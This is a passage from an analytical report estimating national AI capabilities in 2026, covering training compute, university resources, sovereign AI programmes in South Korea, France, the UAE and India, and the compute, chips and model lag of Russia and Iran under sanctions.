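Published papers let a university benefit from experiments it could never have afforded. Code is often even more useful, because it contains details that papers leave out. The Apertus team built its training software on Megatron-LM, which Nvidia publishes. It took 7 × 10^22 FLOP to develop one of the methods in Megatron-LM, which splits a model's layers across chips, but anyone can now use it for free. Companies publish the code for whole models less often. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code.

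Other knowledge passes directly between people who work together. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) says that technical support from Nvidia and HPE, the company that built Alps, was instrumental to the project's success. An institution under sanctions would have to do without such help. People also carry methods from one project to another. Valentina Pyatkin, for instance, is an author of Olmo 3 at Ai2 and a member of the core team for Apertus 1.5 at ETH Zurich. Students who work on a training run learn to repair failures that no course covers, and they take that experience with them when they graduate.

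This ability can move quickly when researchers change jobs. Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo project, and Ranjay Krishna, an expert on models that handle both images and text. All three kept their university posts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. The university's staff list would therefore not change, and some of their future papers will carry its name, even though they now build models for Microsoft.

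National migration figures are too coarse to reveal such moves. Stanford HAI reports that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States, as a twelve-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Both figures are negligible next to the country's total of about 220,000. The loss of three people mattered far more to a project like Olmo. The number of specialists per capita is also a poor measure of frontier ability. Switzerland and Singapore have the most, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each, but neither has trained a frontier model.

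### Why publication counts mislead

Publication counts are a poor guide to which institutions can train frontier models. Academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, almost the reverse of their shares of notable models. Citation counts are not much better. Australia contributed to 14 of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers, more than any country except the United States and China (if Hong Kong is counted with China), but had no model among the top 200 in Microsoft's 2025 report. A paper does not need a large cluster to be influential, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* argues in its title, so influential papers are weak evidence of access to large clusters.

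Publication counts can also understate ability, especially for companies. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. A secretive state laboratory would look equally weak by this measure.

Stanford HAI counts only publications in English, and in 2024 it could not assign 39% of them to any country, so a sudden fall in a country's share may reflect missing addresses. The contents of papers are more informative than their number. A paper that describes how a team recovered from crashes on 1,000 chips is direct evidence of experience with large-scale computing, which a hundred papers on small models would not provide.

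### A checklist for one university

1. Find the largest block of connected chips that one team can use, and for how many weeks a year. Include time on public supercomputers only if the university has already won it. Two months on 256 H100s at 40% utilisation provides about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Olmo 3 32B took.
2. Compare the result with what it takes to run Kimi K3 (20 to 32 H100s) or to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute (about 1,100 H100s for 90 days).
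3. Ask which current staff have worked on a large training run, how many chips it used and what utilisation they achieved. Ai2 reached about 41% with Olmo 3 32B. Check whether those people also work for a company.
4. Identify the strongest model the university has released, who trained its original weights, and how far it was behind the frontier on an outside test.
5. Check how long the funding lasts and whether the funder will pay for model training.
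6. Use papers to find out what the researchers know how to do, and ignore the total number.

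## Assessing national AI programmes outside the United States and China

Countries that can buy chips legally rarely need to hide them. Their governments are more likely to overstate what they have, often by announcing clusters and models long before these exist. Most such announcements are now labelled "sovereign AI", meaning government-backed efforts to control AI chips, models or data at home.

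### What the CNAS index counts

The think tank CNAS tracks national AI projects outside the United States and China in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines a project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit link to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. According to its methodology, the index excludes purely regulatory measures and general digital strategies.

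The index in CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) covered 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. But 40% of the countries had only one project, and ten countries accounted for nearly 40% of the projects. Most projects build infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, and about a third build or adapt models.

About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, and about two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The index's own page gives a lower from-scratch share of about a third (21 of about 63 projects), possibly because some projects do not disclose how they made their models. Of the 25 projects that name a base model, 14 used Meta's Llama.

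### Why a count of projects does not measure capability

The index counts every project once, whatever its size. France's Adastra2, a section of a supercomputer with 112 AMD chips, counts the same as Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and a planned Spanish supercomputer whose chips nobody has yet specified. The index excludes privately financed models, however good they are.

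Budgets are no better as a measure. CNAS warns that its investment totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Budgets also cover much more than chips. At the customs estimates of $35,000 to $50,000 per GPU for servers, the $3.54 billion budget for Abu Dhabi's cloud would buy 70,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but the index lists only a little over 4,000. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, but neither had a model among the top 200 in Microsoft's 2025 report.

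### Five tests for an announced programme

The assessor can apply the following tests in order. If the cluster is not running, the remaining answers describe a plan.

| Test | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster running? | Results from users, a published speed test, satellite images of working cooling | A budget, a signed agreement, a target in gigawatts |
| Who owns and operates it? | A contract that names both | The word "sovereign" in the project's name |
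| Is the model from scratch or adapted, and from whose weights? | A technical report whose figures fit the training formula | A press release that calls the model home-grown |
| Who outside the developer has tested it? | A score from a tester who ran the model, with the version of the test | The developer's own scores, victory in a national contest |
| Would it survive the loss of foreign chips, cloud or staff? | Weights and chips at home, local engineers who have trained a large model | A local data centre that a foreign company runs |

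SK Telecom's A.X K1, a South Korean model, shows how to check a claim of training from scratch. CNAS lists 33 billion active parameters, about 10 trillion training tokens, and 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. The training formula gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At full rated speed, the chips could have done 6.5 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a plausible utilisation of 20% to 31%. This does not prove that the weights were random at the start, but the claim would be suspect if the model had needed ten times as much compute as the developer's chips could supply.

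### South Korea: several models from scratch

South Korea has the best-documented programme of the four cases here. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a national model, with subsidies for compute, data and researchers. Fifteen consortia applied and five entered the first round. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) gives the total budget as about $350 million.

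The government let contestants copy a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from new weights. In January 2026 it disqualified the internet company Naver, whose model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen.

The four teams in the second round published their models in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis scored them in August on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. The table also includes the best closed model of the time, taken from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), and an older Abu Dhabi model, taken from Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*.

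| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic, United States | 63 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 |
| K2-V2 | LLM360, United Arab Emirates | 14 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 51 in March on a slightly earlier version of the index, so Motif 3 was at least about four months behind the frontier at release. The ministry in charge of the contest had aimed for 95% of the best models' performance, which would have required a score above 57.

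Motif has fewer than 30 employees and had raised only $17 million. It trained the model on 768 B200s, equal to about 1,900 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, these could supply 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute cost about $15 million, including experiments. Official prices suggest a somewhat higher cost. The ministry expects to pay about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent 1,000 GPUs for one team for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). At that rate, 768 GPUs would cost $23 million for six months. Neither estimate includes salaries or data, and the government spent about $45 million on data for the contestants in the first round.

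Some critics suspected that contestants had tuned their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. A stronger check would be Motif 3's score on the index's October version, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers.

Motif was the team that the government eliminated in August, despite its lead on the index. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the scoring formula also reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four points. The ministry defended the weight it gave to practical use. Kan and colleagues object that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have favoured famous companies. Motif 3 is still the best evidence of what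 a South Korean team can train, while the contest result shows which teams the government will fund.

Kan and colleagues add that Motif may now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. Losing Motif would hurt South Korea, but the country would still have other capable teams. Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4 scored 42 in late August, according to Edaily.

The next programme is much larger but is still only a plan. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier project (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. That is about $290,000 per GPU, so the sum probably covers much more than the servers. The project should start in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

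To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, each of the 10,000 chips would have to do the work of 3.3 H100s. They probably will, since a B200 already does the work of about 2.5. For 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the lower extrapolation for a frontier run in December 2026, each chip would have to do the work of 19. The official target is accordingly modest. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said competing with US companies as equals was unrealistic and named China's best open models as the goal, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*.

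If chip imports stopped, South Korea could keep using its models and existing clusters but would struggle to expand them. Its AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain well behind Nvidia and AMD in scale and software. South Korea has some bargaining power because SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers.

### France: one strong company

France's position depends mainly on Mistral, a private company. On 29 October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026) reports 4,000 GPUs and about two months of training. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip and 40% utilisation, 3,800 chips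 would supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Mistral describes Large 4 as competitive with the world's strongest open-source models, but independent results are less favourable. Artificial Analysis gave the preview a score of 38, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The preview ranked 64th of 225 models. It did better on the separate Cyber Index, where it scored 50, the same as GLM-5.3 Flash.

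Three weeks later, Large 4's score dropped from 38 to 25 because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). An assessor who compared the French model's old score with the American model's new one would get a gap of 20 points instead of 33.

It is also impossible to say whether France or South Korea has the better model, because their models were scored on different versions of the index. Downing calls Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, and South Korea's ministry had said the same of Motif 3 in August. Motif's score of 47 is from version 4.1.1, and Mistral's 38 is from version 4.3.2. Someone would have to run both models on the same version to compare them.

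France controls more of what it uses than most countries, since a French company, Mistral, operates the cluster and trained the weights. The chips are American, although CSET mentions two French chip-design startups, VSORA and Neurxcore. The larger weakness is France's dependence on Mistral alone. Anyone can keep running Large 4, but training a successor would require Mistral's staff and investors. Those investors include South Korea's Samsung, which joined a €3 billion funding round in September.

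### The United Arab Emirates: money and imported chips

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It also has an agreement with the United States for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Neither figure shows how much compute is available today.

Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud is already running. Its roughly 4,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 10,000 H100s and could supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, probably more than Mistral used for Large 4. But the cloud must also serve government offices, and the American company Oracle operates it, so a local team might never get the whole cluster for that long.

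The UAE's published models used far less compute than the Abu Dhabi cloud could supply. Lawfare lists the Falcon models as trained from scratch, but on Amazon's cloud, and says one of them used about 256 H100s. Falcon 3, from December 2024, used 1,024, which could supply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of what the Abu Dhabi cloud could. K2-Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, is an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's creators, so it is evidence of skill in post-training only. K2-V2 scored 14, far below the South Korean models, though it was more than half a year older than they were.

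These results are strong evidence that the country can run and adapt large models. The country probably also has enough chips to train a model as strong as Motif 3 or Mistral Large 4, but the results do not show that a local team can do it.

Losing American support would hurt the United Arab Emirates (UAE) more than France. Oracle or Amazon could withdraw engineers and software as well as future chips. The UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to secure its chip supply.

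### India: many projects

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. It added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest AI clusters. At a summit in Delhi in February, developers presented two government-supported models, Sarvam and Param2. CNAS mentions both but gives no size, chip count or test score for either, so their launch shows that India is developing models but gives little evidence that it can train frontier ones.

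The Carnegie Endowment reports that India's sovereign AI sector has raised over $5.5 billion since 2024, but the money is spread across 1,700 firms. The average is $3.2 million per firm, about a fifth of what Motif 3's compute cost. A few developers could have far more than the average, so the assessor should look for the largest single allocation of chips.

Consensus Drift lists BharatGen, an Indian government-backed project, as one that trains models from scratch and publishes their weights. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's national strategy as aiming for useful deployment, in Indian languages and in services such as health and education, rather than parity with the frontier. A small model can serve those purposes well, and an index built around difficult science and programming tasks would miss much of its value. Such an index would still be the right test of whether India can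 train a frontier-class model.

India gets much of its cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and its AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. The United Arab Emirates also financed one of India's supercomputers. Losing access to foreign suppliers could therefore affect even models that Indian teams trained themselves, unless the developers had their own machines to run them on.

Before judging that India can match South Korea, an assessor would need to know how much compute India used to train its largest from-scratch model and how that model scored in an outside evaluation. The number of projects cannot replace either measure.

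### Whether training a national model is worth the cost

The number of from-scratch models in the index has roughly doubled every year. CNAS attributes this to governments' fear of losing access to foreign providers. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that this fear was realistic. Businesses share the concern, and Mistral now markets Large 4 to them on that basis (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo.

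Kan and colleagues argue that a country can remove this dependence only by training its own model and running it on its own chips. They consider open-weight models insufficient because licences are becoming stricter and developers may stop publishing weights. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. A country that relied on open weights could have nothing newer than a 2027 model in 2028. Kan and colleagues consider Motif's $15 million affordable for every major state.

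Woodward and Rogoyski share the fear but recommend that governments control inference rather than train frontier models, because the billions needed for training would do more for security if spent elsewhere. They advise governments to keep an open-weight model and the machines to run it, use suppliers from more than one country, and regularly practise switching to the open model. They admit that this model is "a floor, not parity" for cyber defence, since attackers may have something better.

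CSET also suggests that rapid adoption of AI can matter more than sovereignty for a country behind the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that countries that fail to deploy AI at scale may lose some of their sovereignty. A health service that waits two years for a national model forgoes the benefits of using a foreign one during that time. However, a government can use foreign models while a local team trains a national one, so adoption and sovereignty conflict most where money and engineers are scarce.

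The two sides disagree partly about price, but they are pricing different things. Motif spent $15 million on a model 16 points below the best closed one, while Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of billions is for matching the frontier. Both strategies need machines for inference, because a national model also has to run somewhere. These machines cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, so a training effort on Motif's scale would add relatively little to the total.

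The main benefit of that extra spending is a team that could keep training models if foreign developers stopped publishing weights. Until then, officials have little reason to prefer a national model to a stronger Chinese or American one, except for particular uses. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed one of Meta's Llama models at that task. Inference capacity alone is better value for most countries as long as strong open weights keep coming, but if they stop, a country without a training team would need years to build one.

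Training a national model does not protect a country from a cut-off in chip supplies. Nvidia provides GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS concludes that national data centres mostly replace dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on American hardware. A government that fears losing its chip supply should therefore buy spare chips and train its own staff to maintain them, whichever models it plans to run.

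## Assessing countries under sanctions: Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally import the Nvidia chips on which most national AI programmes depend, so all three have reason to hide their hardware. They differ in how much they publish. Russia's largest bank, Sber, has released the weights of several large models, from which an assessor can calculate how much compute Sber must have used. Iranian teams have published small adapted models. North Korea has published little beyond research papers.

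The assessments below give low, central and high estimates for each of the five capability levels, as of early December 2026. They also give a confidence label, much as Epoch AI's *Estimation* does for training compute. "High" means at least a 90% chance that the true value is between the low and high estimates, "moderate" about 70%, and "low" about 50%.

### The compute behind Sber's models

On 26 November 2026 Sber published GigaChat 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 708 billion parameters. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that about 41 billion of them are active for each token. Sber raised its pre-training target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45% more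 than DeepSeek-V3 took and a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The same calculation works for Sber's earlier models. The token count for the smallest one comes from *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | Paper of June 2025 | 3 billion | 8.3 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
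| GigaChat 3 Ultra | November 2025 | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 28 billion | About 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 41 billion | 20 trillion (target) | 4.9 × 10^24 |

The 14-trillion-token figure for GigaChat 3 Ultra comes from a software directory entry, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*. A cloud company's page, immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, gives more than 20 trillion for the same model. The lower figure is the right one for a minimum. The table omits GigaChat 3.1 Ultra because it is the same size as GigaChat 3 Ultra and probably started from the same pre-training, so listing both could count one run twice.

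The three largest runs add up to about 10^25 FLOP. This total is a minimum only if Sber's token counts are correct. If GigaChat 4 stopped at 11 trillion tokens, for example, its run took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Sber published intermediate stages of the training along with the finished weights, which gives outsiders some means of checking the counts.

The total leaves out experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate training text. The model card for Sber's GigaChat 3.1 Ultra mentions about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating that many with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take another 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

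If the three final runs took the same share of research compute at Sber as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, Sber used between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for research in total. Supplying that over 18 months would take 2,300 to 5,400 H100s at 40% utilisation.

These figures fit a press estimate of what GigaChat 4 cost to develop. Experts put it at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or roughly $50 to $75 million, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). The final training run would cost $5 to $10 million at ordinary rental prices, or 7% to 20% of that total.

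### Whether Sber trained the models from scratch

The calculation would be worthless if Sber had started from someone else's weights. *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025) alleges that GigaChat 3 is a lightly modified DeepSeek-V3. Its authors are television writers, and moderators of the LessWrong forum rejected the post under a rule against text that relies on a language model. Its technical claims are still worth checking because the weights are public.

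The main evidence that GigaChat 3 was built from DeepSeek's weights is its configuration file, which labels the design "deepseek_v3". Other software uses that label to determine how to run the model, so any model with DeepSeek's design would carry it, whatever its weights. Salute Developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the page of the Sber team that built the model, acknowledges DeepSeek-V3 as an inspiration but says the training did not start from third-party weights. The differences between the models support this account, since GigaChat 3 has 64 layers where DeepSeek-V3 has 61, half as many attention heads, and a different vocabulary. A developer who wanted to disguise copied weights could make such changes, but would then have to retrain much of the network.

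Sber's disclosed chips, about 1,000 V100s and 700 A100s, would have needed about eight and a half months for the job at 40% utilisation, or 13 months using the A100s alone, rather than the years Duo:Uno claims. That is slow but possible, and Sber probably had newer chips as well.

The later models offer stronger evidence. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a design that replaces some of the usual attention layers with a type that needs less compute, and Sber published the base model and training checkpoints. The 3.5 base model scored higher on average than its predecessor in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and took about 40% less compute to train. A team that had only relabelled a foreign model would be unlikely to achieve this.

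There is perhaps a 90% chance that Sber trained its large models from random weights. Comparing GigaChat 3's weights with DeepSeek's could settle most of the remaining doubt. If foreign models generated the 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, Sber's results depend partly on access to those models, even if it trained the weights from scratch.

### How many AI chips Russia has

There is no reliable public count, but several records each cover part of the stock.

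| Evidence | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sber's disclosed V100s and A100s | 340 |
| Three Yandex supercomputers from 2021, with 3,776 A100s | 1,200 |
| AI servers reportedly shipped from India in 2024 | 8,900 |
| Sber's needs, calculated from its models | 2,300–5,400 |

A Bloomberg investigation in October 2024 found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had sent 1,111 Dell servers built for AI to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. If every server held eight H100s, the shipments contained about 8,900 chips. The price of about $270,000 per server is consistent with that configuration.

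Sber may have bought some of the Dell servers, so the last row could overlap with the others. It works as a check on the total and should not be added to it.

Sber's own records show that it uses chips that nobody could legally export to Russia. MERA, a Russian benchmark site, lists 32 H100s as the hardware Sber's GigaChat team used for its GigaChat 3.1 Ultra entry. Tom's Hardware describes Sber's equipment as a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and domestic chips that are not yet competitive for frontier AI. A stockpile from before the invasion of Ukraine could include V100s and A100s but not H100s, which Nvidia began shipping only after the United States restricted exports to Russia in February 2022. Sber must therefore have imported the H100s through intermediaries or rented them.

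Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 at 8-bit precision throughout, which also suggests a cluster of H100s or other recent chips, because the A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. 8-bit training can run up to twice as fast on such chips, so GigaChat 4 would have needed between 800 and 1,600 H100s for 90 days.

A low estimate for Russia is 2,000 H100-equivalents, combining Yandex's machines with the smallest cluster that could plausibly have trained GigaChat 4. Adding the first three rows of the table gives a central estimate of about 10,000. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling into China, and applying that rate to the Indian shipments gives a high estimate of about 37,000. Confidence in the range is moderate because one well-documented case from 2024 accounts for most of it. Even the high estimate is about 0.25% of the chips sold worldwide by January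 2026.

### Whether Chinese chips could close the gap

Reuters reported that during Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian television that the bank hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950, which ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to order. ByteDance had ordered $5.6 billion worth, according to *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026), an article from the small Russian outlet www1.ru. The article also reports that Huawei planned 750,000 of these chips for 2026 and that the share of usable ones remains low.

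Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese buyers could absorb Huawei's entire output. But Sber's needs are small. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, according to Huawei's specifications.

| Purpose | Ascend 950s needed for a 90-day run | Share of Huawei's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Another model with GigaChat 4's compute | 3,200 | 0.4% |
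| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 66,000 | 9% |
| A frontier run (6 × 10^26 FLOP) | 380,000 | 51% |

The Chinese government could easily let Sber have enough Huawei chips for another GigaChat 4, but it would not let one Russian bank have half a year's output while China's own companies are short of chips. These numbers are also based on the assumption that Sber's engineers would get the same utilisation from Huawei's chips as from Nvidia's, which is unlikely at first.

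The version of the chip on sale in May, the 950PR, suits inference. Tom's Hardware did not expect the training version, the 950DT, to ship before the last quarter of 2026. In the near term, Sber could therefore run inference on Chinese chips and free its H100s for training, but it is unlikely to have a GigaChat model trained on Huawei hardware before late 2027.

### How far Russia's best model is behind

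Sber's technical report compares GigaChat 4 with several foreign open-weight models. All scores are percentages, and the DeepSeek scores are for versions of V4.1.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 71.3 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 23.9 | 43.4 | – | – |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 35.4 | 74.3 | – | – |

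Faisal (2026) reports the DeepSWE result in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* and notes that no independent tester had yet scored the model and that Sber left Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight rival, out of its comparison. GigaChat 4 does best on well-known public tests and scores about half as high as DeepSeek on the other two. This pattern is common when developers prepare for particular benchmarks.

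Sber's scores for its previous model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, should also be read with caution. In July, Sber reported a score of 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but its November comparison listed the model at 64.7%. The higher score may be for the separate reasoning version of the model.

Sber's figures, taken at face value, give three estimates of the lag. GigaChat 4 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 12 months earlier, in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed GigaChat 4's Terminal-Bench score almost ten months earlier, in February 2026. On HLE the lag is 16 months, counting from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 answered about 25% of the questions without tools. An outside test would probably show longer lags, so 15 months is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 10 to 24.

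Russia may have caught up somewhat. *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (Dubow, 2025) reports that GigaChat MAX scored 80% on the knowledge test MMLU in November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4 had scored higher. The apparent gain of a few months is weak evidence, because the 20-month lag comes from a different and easier test. In *Import AI 417*, published in June 2025, Clark (2025) expected Russian developers to have trouble competing even among small open-weight models.

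Tests by Russian institutions are of little help in the comparison. *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026), from the Moscow institute Skoltech, reports that GigaChat correctly answered 76.9% of 500 new computer science questions. Using new questions rules out memorised answers, but estimating GigaChat's lag behind foreign models would require their scores on the same questions. The MERA benchmark includes foreign models, but staff at Sber, which develops GigaChat, helped create it.

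Russia is one of perhaps half a dozen countries whose developers have trained a large AI model from scratch. In 2026 Putin said it was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models, according to Euronext, but South Korea, France and Switzerland have all published large models trained from scratch, as have the United States and China. In Sber's own comparison, France's Mistral Large 4 beats GigaChat 4 at command-line work. If "own" in Putin's claim also meant using home-made chips, Russia would not qualify.

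### Yandex, borrowed models and the loss of engineers

Sber's models are unusual in Russia, where many others are fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to immers.cloud. In February 2025 Yandex, the country's largest internet company, released an 8-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. But it started training the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

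Yandex's three supercomputers could supply about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Yandex therefore had enough chips to train a larger model of its own, and seems to have used Qwen to save money and time. However, if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Yandex would lose a starting point that Sber does not need.

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year and not returned. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 but kept a cloud company, now called Nebius, and more than a thousand staff. These losses must have slowed Russian AI, but we can't tell how much from head counts, since few of those who left had ever worked on a large training run. Sber's three large models in 13 months are better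 evidence, and suggest that at least one team kept enough experienced people. If a few dozen of them left, that team could lose the ability to train such models.

### The judgement on Russia

Russian users can also reach foreign models. OpenAI and Microsoft reported in February 2024 that hacking groups linked to the Russian, Iranian and North Korean governments had used OpenAI's models, although OpenAI does not offer its services in those countries.

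| Level | Low | Central | High | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign service | Small groups, until providers ban them | The same, plus Chinese services for companies | Large organisations reach the best US models through resellers | Accounts that providers traced to Russian state groups | High |
| Running Kimi K3 | A small office | 10,000 officials | 150,000 officials | 32 H100s on record; national chip estimate | High for the low figure, moderate above it |
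| Adapting a model | Up to 700 billion parameters | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning on the scale of leading Chinese companies | Sber's post-training of its own 702-billion-parameter model | High |
| From-scratch model, months behind the frontier | 24 | 15 | 10 | GigaChat 4, by Sber's own scores | Moderate |
| Chance of matching the current frontier from scratch by the end of 2027 | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | At most 37,000 H100-equivalents, against 190,000 needed | High |

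The 32 H100s on record match the number Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3. The other two figures in that row assume that a tenth of the country's chips serve the model. The central figure is also lower than the chips' rated speed implies, because software for Kimi K3 runs poorly on the H100.

Russia could train a larger model than GigaChat 4 by pooling its chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten months on all 10,000 H100-equivalents in the central estimate. Sber, Yandex and the other owners would have to stop using those chips for anything else and connect machines in different data centres, so such a run is unlikely before the end of 2027.

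### Iran

In March 2025 Iran's vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, presented a prototype of a national AI platform that is meant to keep working when the country is cut off from the internet. That scenario is realistic, since the government shut down nearly all internet access during the war of June 2025. The presentation is good evidence of a plan, but it does not show that Iranian developers trained the underlying model or how many people the platform can serve.

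Iranian universities and companies have published better evidence of what they can do. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind (2024) by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly 2 billion further tokens of Persian. The training formula gives at most about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or two and a half days on one H100. The company Part AI built Dorna by adapting the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in a similar way. Both projects show that Iranian engineers can adapt small models, but neither needed a large cluster.

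No reliable count of Iran's AI chips exists. The university supercomputer Simorgh, which the government unveiled in 2021, ran at 0.56 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If that speed comes from the usual 64-bit test, about eight H100s would match it. Simorgh is a poor guide to Iran's current capacity, because a few hundred smuggled chips would have many times its computing power.

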